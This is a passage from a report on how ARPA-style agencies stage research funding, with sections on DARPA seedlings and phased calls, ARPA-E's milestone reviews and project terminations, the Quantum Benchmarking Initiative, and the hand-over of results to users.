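A study that helps to sell a program can still be a fair test. In the DARPA digital assistant program that led to Apple's Siri, researchers plotted how well the system performed with machine learning and how well it would have performed without it. Cheney and Van Atta report that the comparison helped to sell the program. It was also informative, because the two lines could have turned out the same.

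Even a fair test compares an idea only with the alternatives available at the time. Elliott spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older language-processing methods for finding causes and effects in text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the whole system with one, and it worked as well or better on the first attempt. He said the original plan had been sound when he pitched it, so it would probably have passed a seedling at the start.

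### How often seedlings become programs

Neither DARPA nor IARPA appears to have published the share of its seedlings that become programs. In a DARPA call that Grantable reposted, the Biological Technologies Office says its awards "often serve" as seedlings for future programs but gives no number. Cheney and Van Atta report that small studies often, but not always, come before DARPA programs. A funder planning its budget needs to know what share of studies lead to a program, and that share could be very low even if most programs began with a study.

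IARPA's archived list can't supply the missing rate. It has more than 50 entries, and most name no later program. The exceptions include Dynamic Deep Displays and a University of Central Florida study of how to work out where a photograph or video was taken, which supported a program called Finder. Many of the descriptions were written before the work finished, and IARPA may have used a result in a program without updating the entry, so counting the named programs would probably give too low a rate.

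Without knowing what share of seedlings become programs, a funder can't use DARPA's experience to estimate how much to spend on seedlings for each program it wants. If each seedling costs $500,000, the funder would spend $1 million per program if half of them become programs, and $10 million if one in 20 does.

Even a published pass rate would not show whether the studies were any good. In the worked example, 26% of seedlings pass and each seedling is worth $6.3 million to the funder. A funder that passed 26% of its seedlings at random would report the same rate but lose about $1.8 million on each. To distinguish between these funders, an outsider would need to know how the later programs turned out and what became of the rejected ideas. Comparing programs that had a seedling with programs that did not would be less reliable, because managers may skip the seedling when an idea already looks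 strong.

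## Writing a program in phases

Once DARPA's leaders approve a program, the manager writes a call for proposals that states the final goal, divides the work into phases and sets targets for each one. Teams that answer it know roughly what they will have to show, and by when, to keep their funding.

DARPA's *Protein ENGineering (PENG)* (2026) is a recent example. The Defense Sciences Office issued the call on 7 August 2026 and tentatively set 19 October as the deadline for full proposals, so the program has no results yet. The goal is a general method for editing proteins inside living cells. An edited protein eventually breaks down, so a treatment could be temporary, unlike gene editing, which changes a cell's DNA permanently. Until now, researchers have mostly needed new chemistry for each protein. DARPA wants to have, within 42 months, a single system that researchers can quickly reprogram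 for proteins it has never been tried on.

### Phases and targets in PENG

The call divides the problem into three technical areas: reaching the right spot on a protein, changing it with reusable chemistry, and making several changes at once without harming the cell. Every team must cover all three, so DARPA can drop any team without leaving the others short of a component. At the start, a team needs strong evidence in at least one or two areas and a credible plan for the rest.

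| Phase | Months | Place in the award | What the teams do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | 1–18 | Base award | Edit proteins of their own choice from at least three structural families |
| 1B | 19–24 | First contract option | Compete head-to-head at editing proteins that DARPA chooses and announces at short notice |
| 2 | 25–42 | Second contract option | Make the system work in more complex tissue and prepare it for users |

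The numerical targets rise between the phases:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of proteins edited | At least 50% of newly forming proteins in the cell, over eight weeks | At least 75% across diverse proteins, over four weeks |
| Reuse of the editing tool | At least three edit sites and more than five edits per tool | At least five edit sites and more than 20 edits per tool |
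| Several edits in one working protein | More than two edits, in more than two cell types | More than three edits, in more than three cell types or lab-grown tissue |
| Stability of the edited protein | Hours to days | More than three weeks |

These targets leave room for interpretation. The call also requires a system "viable" enough for "early feasibility" in Phase 1, which is a matter of judgement. Each team proposes the laboratory methods for verifying its own milestones, so DARPA has to settle much of how to interpret the numerical targets when it negotiates the awards.

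In Phase 1A, a team must edit one protein by month 9 and demonstrate its method to visitors from DARPA by month 12. The team can pick proteins that suit its method, just as a seedling team can pick favourable data. In Phase 1B, DARPA chooses three proteins instead, and each team must show working edits in two of them by month 23.

The pass mark of two out of three affects how often DARPA will stop a good system or continue a weak one. Suppose a good system can edit 80% of the proteins that DARPA might choose, a weak one can edit 30%, and success on one protein doesn't affect success on another. The good system then has a 90% chance of passing and the weak one a 22% chance. If DARPA required all three edits, the chances would fall to 51% and 3%. It would rarely continue a weak system, but it would stop almost half of the good ones. Testing more proteins would distinguish good systems from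 weak ones more reliably, but it would require more laboratory work in a phase that lasts only six months.

A team that passes is still not guaranteed to reach Phase 2. DARPA will select from the teams that took part in Phase 1B, and the call doesn't specify how many it intends to keep. This lets the agency match the number of teams to its budget. But comparing teams can't show whether the best one is good enough, so DARPA also needs the fixed targets.

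### Independent tests

PENG teams send their data to an independent team for checking, but DARPA's *PROtein SEquencing (PROSE)* (2025) gives its test team a larger role. This 36-month program aims to build a device that reads the sequence of building blocks in an unknown protein, so that the armed forces can identify engineered toxins. DARPA will assemble and pay the test team, which will prepare a library of well-studied proteins, bring samples to each performer's laboratory, watch the test and take away the raw data. The government decides which sequences the device has to read.

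The performers must complete five demonstrations of increasing difficulty. At month 6 the device must recognize ten kinds of building block in chains at least 50 units long. The requirement rises to 20 kinds and 100 units at month 12, and to 100 kinds and 300 units by month 35.

Two of the hardest targets are 99% accuracy and a speed of 10 billion building blocks a day. In the 15-month Phase 1, a team only needs to meet them in a computer simulation of the finished device. Phase 2 pays for custom microchips, which are expensive to make, so DARPA wants to check the designs first. But a bad design may pass if the team's simulation is too optimistic, so DARPA may ask for the simulation itself and the experimental data behind it.

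Both calls leave little time to check the final results of a phase. PROSE teams present their designs in month 14, one month before Phase 1 ends. PENG teams deliver their last Phase 1A data in month 18, and Phase 1B begins in month 19. Unless DARPA pauses between phases, it will have to rely largely on earlier demonstrations and monthly meetings. A pause would allow a better check, but someone would have to pay the researchers while they waited.

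### Options, milestone payments and grants

PENG teams must describe every phase and estimate its cost at the start, but DARPA commits only to the base award. The later phases are contract options that the agency can exercise or let lapse, much like the call option described earlier.

If DARPA lets an option lapse, it normally owes nothing for that phase, because it never ordered the work. It still has to pay what it owes for the previous phase.

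Stopping in the middle of a phase usually costs more. Under standard US government procurement rules, an agency can cancel a contract for its own convenience. The contractor can then claim payment for the work it has done and the reasonable costs of winding down, such as settling with suppliers, but not the profit it expected on the rest. PENG uses Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of these rules, so the two sides set the cancellation terms themselves, and the call doesn't specify them.

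A funder can therefore exit cheaply only on certain dates, which in PENG are the ends of months 18 and 24. The last 18 months, over 40% of the program, contain no options. During that time, DARPA's main protection short of cancelling is paying only for completed milestones.

Under this arrangement, the agency and the team agree on a fixed price for each observable event, and the agency pays when the event happens. Some events in PENG are easy to achieve, such as the first, a kick-off meeting with a set of slides. Others, such as editing two of DARPA's three proteins, depend on the science working, and a team that falls short may not be paid for its work. In Phase 2 of PROSE, DARPA may also set extra challenges, such as identifying a new building block, and pay a fixed sum to each performer that succeeds.

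A conventional research grant pays for work in instalments or by reimbursing costs, whether or not the experiments succeed. A poor result may hurt the researchers' next application, but it doesn't normally reduce the current payment. Grants suit questions for which nobody can say in advance what a good result would look like, and they let a team report a failure without losing money.

Milestone payments put more of the risk on the team, which will probably ask for a higher price in return or propose easier milestones. With contract options, the funder can compromise by paying for all the work in one phase whatever the outcome and making only the next phase depend on the results.

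| Arrangement | What the funder pays for | What a poor result costs the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Work done during the grant | Possibly its next grant |
| Contract option | A later phase, if the funder activates it | The later phase |
| Milestone payment | An agreed event, once it happens | The payment for that event |

### Raising the stakes: the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative shows how quickly funding can grow from one stage to the next. Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to do some calculations that ordinary computers can't do in a reasonable time, but existing machines make too many errors for most practical work. DARPA began the initiative in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computing is worth more than it costs. Companies are already trying to build one, so DARPA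 is paying largely for the chance to examine their work.

DARPA publishes the ceiling for each award and a list of participating companies, and its *Stage B Selection* (2025) gives the length of the first two stages. IonQ, one of the companies, says its Stage C work will run through 2029.

| Stage | What DARPA examines | Length | Ceiling per company | Active companies, 8 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
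| A | The concept for a useful machine | Six months | $1 million | 2 |
| B | The research plan, its risks and the prototypes it needs | One year | $15 million | 7 |
| C | Whether the machine can work as designed, including hardware tests | Through 2029 for IonQ | $300 million | 6 |

DARPA can take a company through the first two stages for at most $16 million, about 5% of the maximum for all three. The early reviews focus on concepts and plans, which experts can assess far more cheaply than a full set of hardware.

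DARPA (2025) announced in April 2025 that it had chosen 18 companies for Stage A, after reading short written proposals and hearing a day-long presentation from each. It eventually named 16, and 11 of those had reached Stage B by 6 November 2025. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered Stage C on 7 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through an earlier pilot program. IBM (2026) says that independent experts will now test its hardware, its engineering and the overall design.

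An outsider can't work out a pass rate from these numbers. The seven Stage B companies that did not advance in October are all still active in Stage B, so DARPA has not publicly dropped any of the 11. The five named companies that had not reached Stage B by November 2025 are missing from the current list, but this doesn't prove they failed, because DARPA removes a company when it completes a stage and relists it only when it has a new contract. The planned lengths are also only a rough guide. Google joined Stage A in September 2025 and was still there 13 months later.

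The initiative has no fixed number of places. DARPA judges each company on its own merits and says that several, one or none may turn out to have a workable plan. Judging companies separately suits a program meant to find out whether something is possible, because a ranking would produce a winner even if no company could build the machine.

DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033. It points out that different technologies face different obstacles, so a problem that stops one company may not stop the others. If the six companies in Stage C had equal and independent chances, each would need only about an 11% chance of success for there to be a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. Their chances are probably not fully independent, and DARPA is forecasting the results of its own program.

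Judging companies separately makes the total cost harder to predict. The ceilings for the four new Stage C companies add up to $1.2 billion, more than a quarter of DARPA's enacted budget for 2026, though the work will take about three years. If all seven companies in Stage B also advanced, they could add another $2.1 billion. DARPA says it will evaluate every viable approach it has money for. IonQ says that anything beyond the first instalment of its award depends on Congress and on later decisions at DARPA. A company therefore can't treat the full $300 million as guaranteed when it hires staff or orders equipment.

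New companies can still enter. In *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026), DARPA invited organizations it had not yet funded under the initiative to apply for Stage A, especially those with different approaches. This reduces the risk of excluding a strong candidate, as happened when Have Blue's first list left out Lockheed. A late entrant still has to pass the cheap stages before it can receive the large award.

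### Choosing the teams

At the gates, DARPA can only choose among teams it has already funded. PENG teams start with an abstract, as seedling teams do. Reviewers then assess each full proposal against the published criteria, without comparing it with the others. A proposal is "selectable" if its strengths outweigh its weaknesses. This standard is low, so DARPA may have more selectable proposals than it can fund, and someone has to use judgement to choose between them.

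The best evidence on how program managers use this judgement comes from ARPA-E, which asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its program directors depart from the scores. The agency's director makes the final decision and nearly always follows the program directors' advice. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. A typical proposal had three reviews.

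They compared the directors' choices with a strict ranking by score. If a program funded nine proposals, for example, they checked which of the nine were among the nine with the highest scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would have missed the cut if ARPA-E had ranked proposals by their average score. Ranking by each proposal's lowest score would have excluded 52%, and ranking by its highest would have excluded 47%. So about half of the projects were funded because a director departed from the scores.

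The directors still gave weight to the reviewers' scores. If they had chosen without regard to scores, about 69% of the projects they selected would have fallen below the cut. An extra point in the average score, on a five-point scale, raised the chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 under a strict ranking.

When two proposals had the same average score, the directors tended to prefer the one on which reviewers disagreed more. This result was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A related but more robust finding was that directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and that a low rating from another reviewer did little to deter them.

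This preference makes sense for an agency that can stop projects. A proposal that divides experts may have a wider range of possible outcomes, and under Roberts and Weitzman's rule greater uncertainty makes a staged project more attractive. But disagreement is only a rough measure of uncertainty, because reviewers can also disagree when one of them doesn't know the subject well.

On average, the low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on early measures: publications, patents and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. This suggests that the directors did not sacrifice short-term results by overruling the scores. It doesn't show that they chose better than a ranking would have, because nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals they rejected would have turned out. The measures also stop by early 2016, too soon to show whether any project had transformed an energy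 technology. The study is a working paper without peer review, and Kearney is an investor at a firm that supports some ARPA-E-funded companies.

A manager who can overrule the experts can also favour friends and familiar firms. This is a reasonable worry at DARPA, because Cheney and Van Atta describe managers there funding researchers they already know. The ARPA-E study can't settle the question, because Goldstein and Kearney removed identifying information from the data before analysing it. They found that reviewers' scores for a team's qualifications had little or no relationship to selection, so directors were not simply choosing the teams with the most impressive records. But a director could still have favoured a less distinguished team because of a personal connection.

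Handing the decision to a peer review panel would not necessarily remove the problem, because peer review has the same weakness when reviewers belong to a small circle. ARPA-E assigns a proposal to another program director when the usual one has a conflict of interest. PROSE bars companies from advising DARPA while they work for it as performers, unless the deputy director grants a waiver. Neither rule covers ordinary acquaintance. A later independent test on proteins that the team did not choose offers some protection, because a well-connected team still has to make its method work, but it doesn't help an unknown team that the manager never funded.

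## Reviewing projects and stopping them

Once teams start work, staging is worthwhile only if the funder notices trouble and acts on it. ARPA-style agencies claim to be good at this. In its budget request for 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) told Congress that ARPA-E's strict milestones let the agency move money rapidly towards "only the most promising technologies".

ARPA-E is also the agency where outsiders can best check the claim. For the National Academies' 2017 review, consultants examined the agency's internal records from its first six years, including the quarterly reports on each project. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) knew of no other quantitative study based on an ARPA-style agency's internal program data. All four had worked on the review as committee members or consultants, so most of the evidence on stopping comes from one set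 of records and a small group of researchers.

### ARPA-E's quarterly review

Before work starts, the team and the program director agree on a budget, a length and a list of milestones. In the years the National Academies studied, awards averaged $2.3 million and none exceeded $9.1 million. Projects were planned to last between six months and four years.

Every quarter the team reports its progress and meets the program director, who usually brings technical advisers. Congress requires program directors to recommend restructuring or ending a project when necessary.

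The program director also gives the project a colour for its technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance. Green means the project is on track. Yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover. Red means it has missed a go/no-go milestone, or one of similar importance, and may not recover.

Over all the quarters in the data, directors rated overall performance green 55% of the time, yellow 38% and red 7%. Only 9% of projects stayed green from start to finish, but 61% never had a red quarter. The colours also tended to persist:

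| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If each rating depended only on the one before it, a red project would have about a 28% chance of being green a year later and a 26% chance of being red. So a red rating is a serious warning, but many projects recover from it.

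These figures make recovery look somewhat more likely than it is. Each row adds up to 100% without a column for projects that ended, so a project that ARPA-E stopped after a red quarter drops out of the table, and only the projects somebody thought worth continuing remain.

The person who chooses the colour may also have recommended the project, which is the same conflict of interest described earlier at DARPA. ARPA-E reduces this conflict in two ways. Program directors serve three-year terms, and 70% of projects changed director at least once, so the official who judges a late milestone is often not the one who picked the team. The directors also spend a week together in the office twice a month, where they are expected to criticize one another's plans openly. ARPA-E borrowed this practice of "constructive confrontation" from the chip maker Intel. Former program directors told the Academies'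 committee that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it.

The consultants found no significant relationship between a change of director and either early termination or a final rating of red or green, after allowing for the type of organization, the size of the award and the planned length. This is mildly reassuring for a funder worried about losing continuity, but there were so few terminations that the test could easily have missed a real effect. The result also gives no support to the hope that new directors will be more willing to stop their predecessors' projects.

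### Moving the milestones

When a team misses a milestone, ARPA-E discusses the reason. The director and the technical advisers try to work out what the team has learned, which is hard to judge from a pass or fail alone. If the target was too ambitious, they may lower, postpone or delete it. If the team met its target easily, they may make the later ones harder or bring them forward.

At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. For 17% of projects, this happened in at least a quarter of the periods measured, or about once a year. Milestone changes were probably more common than these figures suggest, because the agency's database had no separate entry for a change to a target or due date, so such changes could go uncounted.

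Azoulay and colleagues report that ARPA-E was more likely to expand a project's budget or length than to cut it. The average project gained $0.2 million, about 9% of an average award, and half a year, about a fifth of a typical project of two to three years. Many teams therefore seem to have received more time without much more money.

This flexibility makes the colours harder to interpret. Suppose a battery team has to reach a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour but gets stuck at $130, so the project turns red. If the director then changes the milestone to $130, the project can turn green again although the battery is no better. The new milestone may be sensible, since a $130 battery might still be useful and the team may have learned why the last $30 is so hard to cut. But someone who sees only the colours can't tell whether the team solved the problem or the director changed the milestone.

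The Academies' committee could not separate the two either. The consultants found that milestone changes and colours were correlated, but did not establish which caused the other. The committee wrote that, to find out, ARPA-E would have to record exactly why each milestone changed, and researchers would need a comparison group of projects, which is very hard to create inside a government program.

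A target set for the whole program is harder to relax for one team. GRIDS, ARPA-E's 2010 program on electricity storage for the grid, would fund only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. According to Azoulay and colleagues, that figure later became the industry's usual benchmark. A director who relaxes one team's milestone can still compare the team's result with the original target if the records keep both.

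### How many projects ARPA-E stopped

ARPA-E ended 25 projects early. The National Academies describe them as 25 of 440 completed projects, which would be just under 6%. But according to the same chapter, 471 projects had begun by the end of 2015 and only 234 had ended, so the 440 probably include projects that were still running.

ARPA-E stopped about 11% of the 234 projects that had finished. That probably overstates how often a project eventually gets stopped, because the agency was young and growing, and stopped projects finish sooner than those that run to their planned end. The share of all 471 projects was about 5%, which is too low because ARPA-E could still stop some of those under way. The eventual rate for these early projects was probably between the two.

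ARPA-E rejects far more projects before funding them than it stops afterwards. It received 10,227 concept papers, the short descriptions most applicants submit first, and encouraged 19% of the applicants to send a full application. It then chose 24% of the full applications. About 5% of concept papers led to an offer to negotiate an award. By comparison, the agency stopped perhaps one in 10 or 20 of the projects it funded, even though the funded teams gave it much better evidence than the applications had.

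Failure to meet milestones was the most common reason for ending a project early, and 22 of the 25 projects that ended early were red in their last quarter. But ARPA-E appears to have let about three-quarters of the projects that were ever red run to their planned end. This estimate assumes that 39% of the 234 finished projects, or about 91, had at least one red quarter, and that ARPA-E stopped 22 of those while they were red. If the 39% applies to 440 projects instead, the share is closer to 87%.

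Both figures are well above the 53% at which staging stopped being worthwhile in the worked example. But that calculation assumed that the funder picks at random which failures to continue and still has to pay for the whole program. ARPA-E's directors knew a lot about each project, and by the time one turned red the agency had usually spent part of the money.

If ARPA-E had ended every project after two red quarters in a row, its record would have been very different. It would have stopped roughly a quarter of its projects, since 39% had a red quarter and about two-thirds of red quarters were followed by another. The Academies' committee saw good reasons to avoid such a rule. For example, a lead researcher might have been ill for a few months, and some projects with consecutive red quarters did recover and run to full term.

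A project near its end can also be worth finishing even if its chances of success would have been too low to justify starting it, as in the worked example. Suppose a $2.3 million project has a third of its budget left, and stopping it would free that money to go toward a new project of the same size and potential value. If new projects succeed 10% of the time, the old one is worth finishing when its chances are above about 3.3%.

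By the same calculation, a team asking for more money should have to meet a higher standard than a team asking only to finish what it started. If the director adds $0.5 million to the struggling project, finishing it costs about 55% as much as a new project, so its chance of success has to be at least 5.5% to justify the extension.

### Two cancellations in a program on power electronics

SWITCHES, an ARPA-E program that began in 2014, shows how these reviews worked. It funded new kinds of transistor to control large electric currents in applications such as car motors, solar inverters and the power grid. More than 95% of industrial equipment of this kind used silicon, which becomes inefficient above about 400 to 500 volts. Other materials could in theory do much better, but they were expensive and manufacturers had little reason to risk using them.

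The program's main target was a device that could handle 1,200 volts and 100 amps and cost less than ten cents per amp. ARPA-E funded 14 projects, 11 of them on gallium nitride, two on diamond and one on silicon carbide. About half of the teams designed transistors, and the rest worked on better material to build them on.

The program director's team was in contact with each project at least ten times a year, through quarterly and annual reviews, calls and site visits, and it documented changes to milestones. Within two years it had cancelled two of the 14 projects. The National Academies took this as evidence of "robust and active oversight".

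The two cancellations show that the program director was willing to stop work early, when there was still money to save. They are weaker evidence that he chose the right projects to stop. To judge that, the committee would have needed to compare the cancelled teams' results with those of the weakest teams that continued. The committee also chose SWITCHES because the program could have a broad impact, warned that the case studies in its report were not representative, and had the funded teams review and approve the case studies.

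The program's design made it easier to stop a project, because several teams were trying rival ways to produce better gallium nitride. Stopping one of the two diamond projects would have ended half of the program's work on diamond. A director who judges each project only by its own milestones could miss this difference.

### What the project data can't show

Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data to examine how staff decisions to end, shrink or expand a project depended on its performance, and what the projects produced.

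The staff changed projects often, and changed schedules more often than budgets. Bad news affected their decisions more than good news did. According to Azoulay and colleagues, projects with good ratings were likely to get more money, and those that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management reduced the overall risk of the agency's portfolio.

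Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with a reduced budget or a shortened schedule were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size. They would compare a project cut from $3 million to $2 million with others that ended up at about $2 million, so having less money to spend does not explain the difference.

This has at least three possible explanations. The staff may have recognized weak projects and cut them, in which case the poor output reflects good judgement. The cut itself may have lowered output, for instance if researchers left or spent their time reorganizing the work. Or the cut may have removed the final months, when teams often write papers and file patents. A team that had planned a smaller project from the start would have left time for this.

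The first explanation supports giving staff the power to cut projects, and the second is a reason to use it sparingly. The data can't distinguish between them, because the staff chose which projects to cut and nobody knows what those projects would have produced if they had continued. For the same reason, nobody can count how many projects ARPA-E was wrong to stop. To do so, an outsider would have to find out whether the 25 stopped teams, or others using the same ideas, later succeeded with money from elsewhere.

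ARPA-E has also been slow to share what it learns from failure. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the National Academies' second evaluation of the agency, published in August 2026, recommended that ARPA-E do more to measure and communicate the effects of its funding, including the lessons from projects that missed their milestones. If other researchers never hear why a project failed, they may repeat it, and the funder loses part of the benefit of stopping it.

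### When changing a project is better than ending it

Defenders of these agencies could reply, drawing on McGrath and colleagues, that counting terminations misses most of what good managers do. A manager who chooses well and can also redirect or resize a project will never do worse than one who can only continue or stop it. A low termination rate might therefore mean that ARPA-E's directors fixed problems before they became hopeless.

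This argument has some merit. If a team finds that one material cracks but another doesn't, it would be wasteful to end the contract, dismiss the researchers and hold a new competition for work that the same people could start next week. The argument is strongest when the final goal stays the same and only the approach changes.

It is weaker when the team changes the goal. Adner and Levinthal's objection applies here, because a team that is free to redefine success can always find a reason to continue. ARPA-E's average extension of half a year fits two explanations equally well. Good managers may be extending projects that need a little more time, or managers who dislike saying no may be granting six more months because that is easier than defending a termination.

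Schick, who co-wrote the 2017 review, told Inside Climate News that stopping on learning that something can't be done is not a failure, and added, "It's a failure if you keep going." This is a good principle for a funder, but a missed milestone rarely proves that a project can't succeed, so the funder still has to decide how low the chance of success must be to justify stopping.

The Department of Energy's claim is only partly right. ARPA-E does stop projects, mainly for missing milestones, which many research funders rarely do. But "only the most promising technologies" is an exaggeration, because the agency let most of its red projects continue and gave the average project more time and money. The staff mostly adjusted projects and terminated them as a last resort. The data don't show whether they adjusted too much.

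### How whole programs end at DARPA

Outsiders know much less about how often DARPA stops work. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a lack of access to internal records had held back research on the agency. As far as they knew, only two academic researchers, Roland and Shiman, had been allowed into its archives, to research a history of its work on machine intelligence. Without such records, outsiders can't calculate a DARPA termination rate to compare with ARPA-E's.

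A single stopping rate for DARPA's whole history would be misleading, and a rate from one period would be a poor guide to others, because the agency's approach changed. Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tether in the 2000s both emphasized go/no-go reviews, and under Tether an unmet milestone could end a project. In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA was more inclined to issue broad calls and rely on choosing the right people.

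Individual programs show different ways a program can end. DARPA's Airborne Launch Assist Space Access program is close to a textbook case of stopping for technical reasons. It aimed to launch small satellites for less than $1 million each, using a rocket carried by a fighter jet. The design depended on a new propellant that combined fuel and oxidizer in a single liquid. The propellant was the most dangerous part, and it was tested on the ground before anyone attached the rocket to a crewed aircraft. It exploded in those tests in 2015, and DARPA gave up its plan to launch the rocket.

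The Experimental Spaceplane program, also called XS-1, ended because Boeing, which was building the vehicle, withdrew. DARPA wanted a reusable craft that could fly ten times in ten days. It paid three companies for early designs, then in 2017 chose Boeing alone to build the craft with up to $146 million of government money and some of Boeing's own. In January 2020 Boeing announced that it was withdrawing immediately and would spend its money on other programs. DARPA had no second team to turn to. It had taken the same risk with Have Blue, when it funded only Lockheed's aircraft. A company that shares the costs also has the option to stop, and may do so when the funder would rather continue.

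The reason for DRACO, a nuclear-powered rocket that DARPA was developing with NASA, weakened during the program. The agencies had planned a test flight for 2027, but the project ended in 2025. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, explained that launches had become much cheaper. A nuclear engine needs less propellant than a chemical one for the same journey, but that saving is worth less when carrying propellant into space costs less. Have Blue had milestones for the aircraft, which the Air Force still wanted. A program like DRACO needs a review of whether success would still be useful, because a team can meet every technical target and still produce something that nobody needs any more. Priorities can change at other agencies too, and ARIA has cancelled a planned phase of its AI safety research, which this report discusses later.

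The Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market for political reasons before trading had begun. DARPA was funding the project, an online market in which traders would bet on political and economic events in the Middle East so that prices would give a running forecast. On 28 July 2003 two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as a market for betting on terrorism and assassination, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. The decision may have been unavoidable once the story was in the news, but it meant that the market's ability to forecast was never tested.

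Of the four programs, only the satellite launcher ended because of a technical result. The other three ideas might have worked, so a later funder can't conclude that an idea failed just because its program was cancelled. Four well-known cases can't show which cause is most common, because programs that end in an explosion or a scandal attract more attention than those that DARPA quietly lets lapse.

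Large political cancellations can also make ordinary technical stops harder. In 2025 the Department of Energy cancelled 345 projects across its science and energy innovation offices, which the EFI Foundation (2026), an energy policy group, calls unprecedented. That total covers far more than ARPA-E, so it is little evidence of how that agency treats missed milestones. Congress responded to the cancellations in the 2026 budget by forbidding the department to end an award on the grounds that it no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities". The rule still appears to allow the department to stop a project that has failed a technical test. But such a rule gives a funder a stronger reason to write the test into the award, so that nobody mistakes a technical decision for a political one.

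### A tournament with a common score

Eight years after the Policy Analysis Market, IARPA began a forecasting program that made it much easier to stop projects. It invited five research teams to predict world events, such as whether a leader would lose office or a country would sign an agreement by a certain date. Each team could recruit its own volunteers and combine their forecasts however it liked. IARPA gave every team the same questions and scoring rule, and ran a separate control group whose average forecast served as a baseline.

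The rule, known as the Brier score, measures the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. In its simplest form, someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A team can't improve its average by overstating its confidence, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and the team can't argue afterwards that it was nearly right.

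IARPA also set its targets in advance. In the first year, a team's forecasts had to be 20% more accurate than the control group's, and the margin was due to rise to 50% by the fourth. According to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, his team beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It was so far ahead of the other four teams that IARPA dropped them after two years. This is Tetlock's account of his own team's success, but IARPA designed and judged the contest.

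IARPA faced almost none of the difficulties that make it hard to stop projects at ARPA-E. The teams did not control the questions or the outcomes, so they couldn't move their milestones. More questions closed every few weeks and added to the evidence, whereas an ARPA-E team may have one important experiment in a year. IARPA could also measure each team against the control group, a fixed standard, so it did not have to rely on ranking the teams.

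Even so, the scores measured whole teams, and a team can win because it recruits better volunteers or because it combines their forecasts better. IARPA could be fairly sure that it had kept the best team, but less sure that the other four had no methods worth saving. It also favoured questions that closed within about a year, because it needed results before its next decision. The tournament therefore could not test how well teams forecast events ten years ahead.

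Dropping four teams was also less painful than ending a program, because the research continued toward the same goal and IARPA could fund the method that was working. An ARPA-E director who stops the only project on a material gives up that line of research as well as the team. This may explain some of the reluctance in the quarterly data better than weakness of will does.

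## Scaling up the work that succeeds

Even a team that passes its last gate loses its funding. DARPA and ARPA-E usually fund a team until it has a convincing result, such as a working prototype, and then move on to other ideas. Somebody else has to turn that result into a product that people can buy or soldiers can use. This hand-over is called transition.

The value of staging depends heavily on whether successful programs are scaled up. In the worked example, success was worth $150 million as soon as the program met its goal. If only half of successful programs are scaled up and the rest are worth nothing, success is worth $75 million on average, and the value of the staged approach falls from $6.3 million to $0.3 million per idea.

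The next step also tends to cost more than the research. Energy investors use the term "valley of death" for the difficulty of raising money to take a new technology from development to full-scale demonstration and sale. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020), companies used $4.6 billion in federal loan guarantees to build five large solar plants. By comparison, ARPA-E's total funding up to late 2020 was $3.3 billion.

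### Arranging for someone to take over

DARPA's results reach the armed forces by three main routes. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) traced these routes for about 50 products from the 1990s. DARPA paid for the study, which used its authors' own ratings of each product's impact.

| Who takes over from DARPA | Share of products | When it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A military office that buys equipment | About 60% | The office, or the troops it serves, already wants the product |
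| A company that later sells to the military | About 30% | The product also has a civilian market, so the company will invest its own money |
| A military laboratory | About 10% | The technology needs more research, and the laboratory knows enough to finish it |

Products that went through companies had the highest average impact, and those that went through military laboratories had the lowest. Nearly 90% of all the products had at least been tested as prototypes in realistic conditions by the time they left DARPA. This suggests that buyers want mature technology, but Richardson did not know how mature the failures were, so he couldn't tell from this figure how much maturity helped. Many of DARPA's military customers complained that the agency stopped too early.

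A funder can look for the next payer before it commits to an expensive phase, as DARPA did when it refused to build Have Blue without Air Force backing. In a useful agreement, the user specifies what result it wants, by when, and how much money it will set aside if the team achieves it. The US military calls this a technology transition agreement. It gives the team a clear target, but the user's budget or priorities can still change before the team finishes the work.

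The user may also have reasons to prefer the equipment it already has. DARPA's director, Winchell, said at a May 2026 speech that what blocks a transition "depends" on the program, but he singled out the Pentagon's process for setting requirements and buying equipment. Zoldi reports that he thinks some officials avoid fair tests because they don't want a new technology to displace an old one. An agreement on the test is therefore most useful if both sides make it before anyone knows which technology will win.

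Winchell's "gold standard" was a program that transitioned at "negative three months". Another government agency started work on DARPA's idea three months before the program's planned launch, and DARPA spent nothing. This is an excellent outcome but would be an odd target for a research funder, because if users are ready to pay before the research begins, the funder's money is probably more useful elsewhere.

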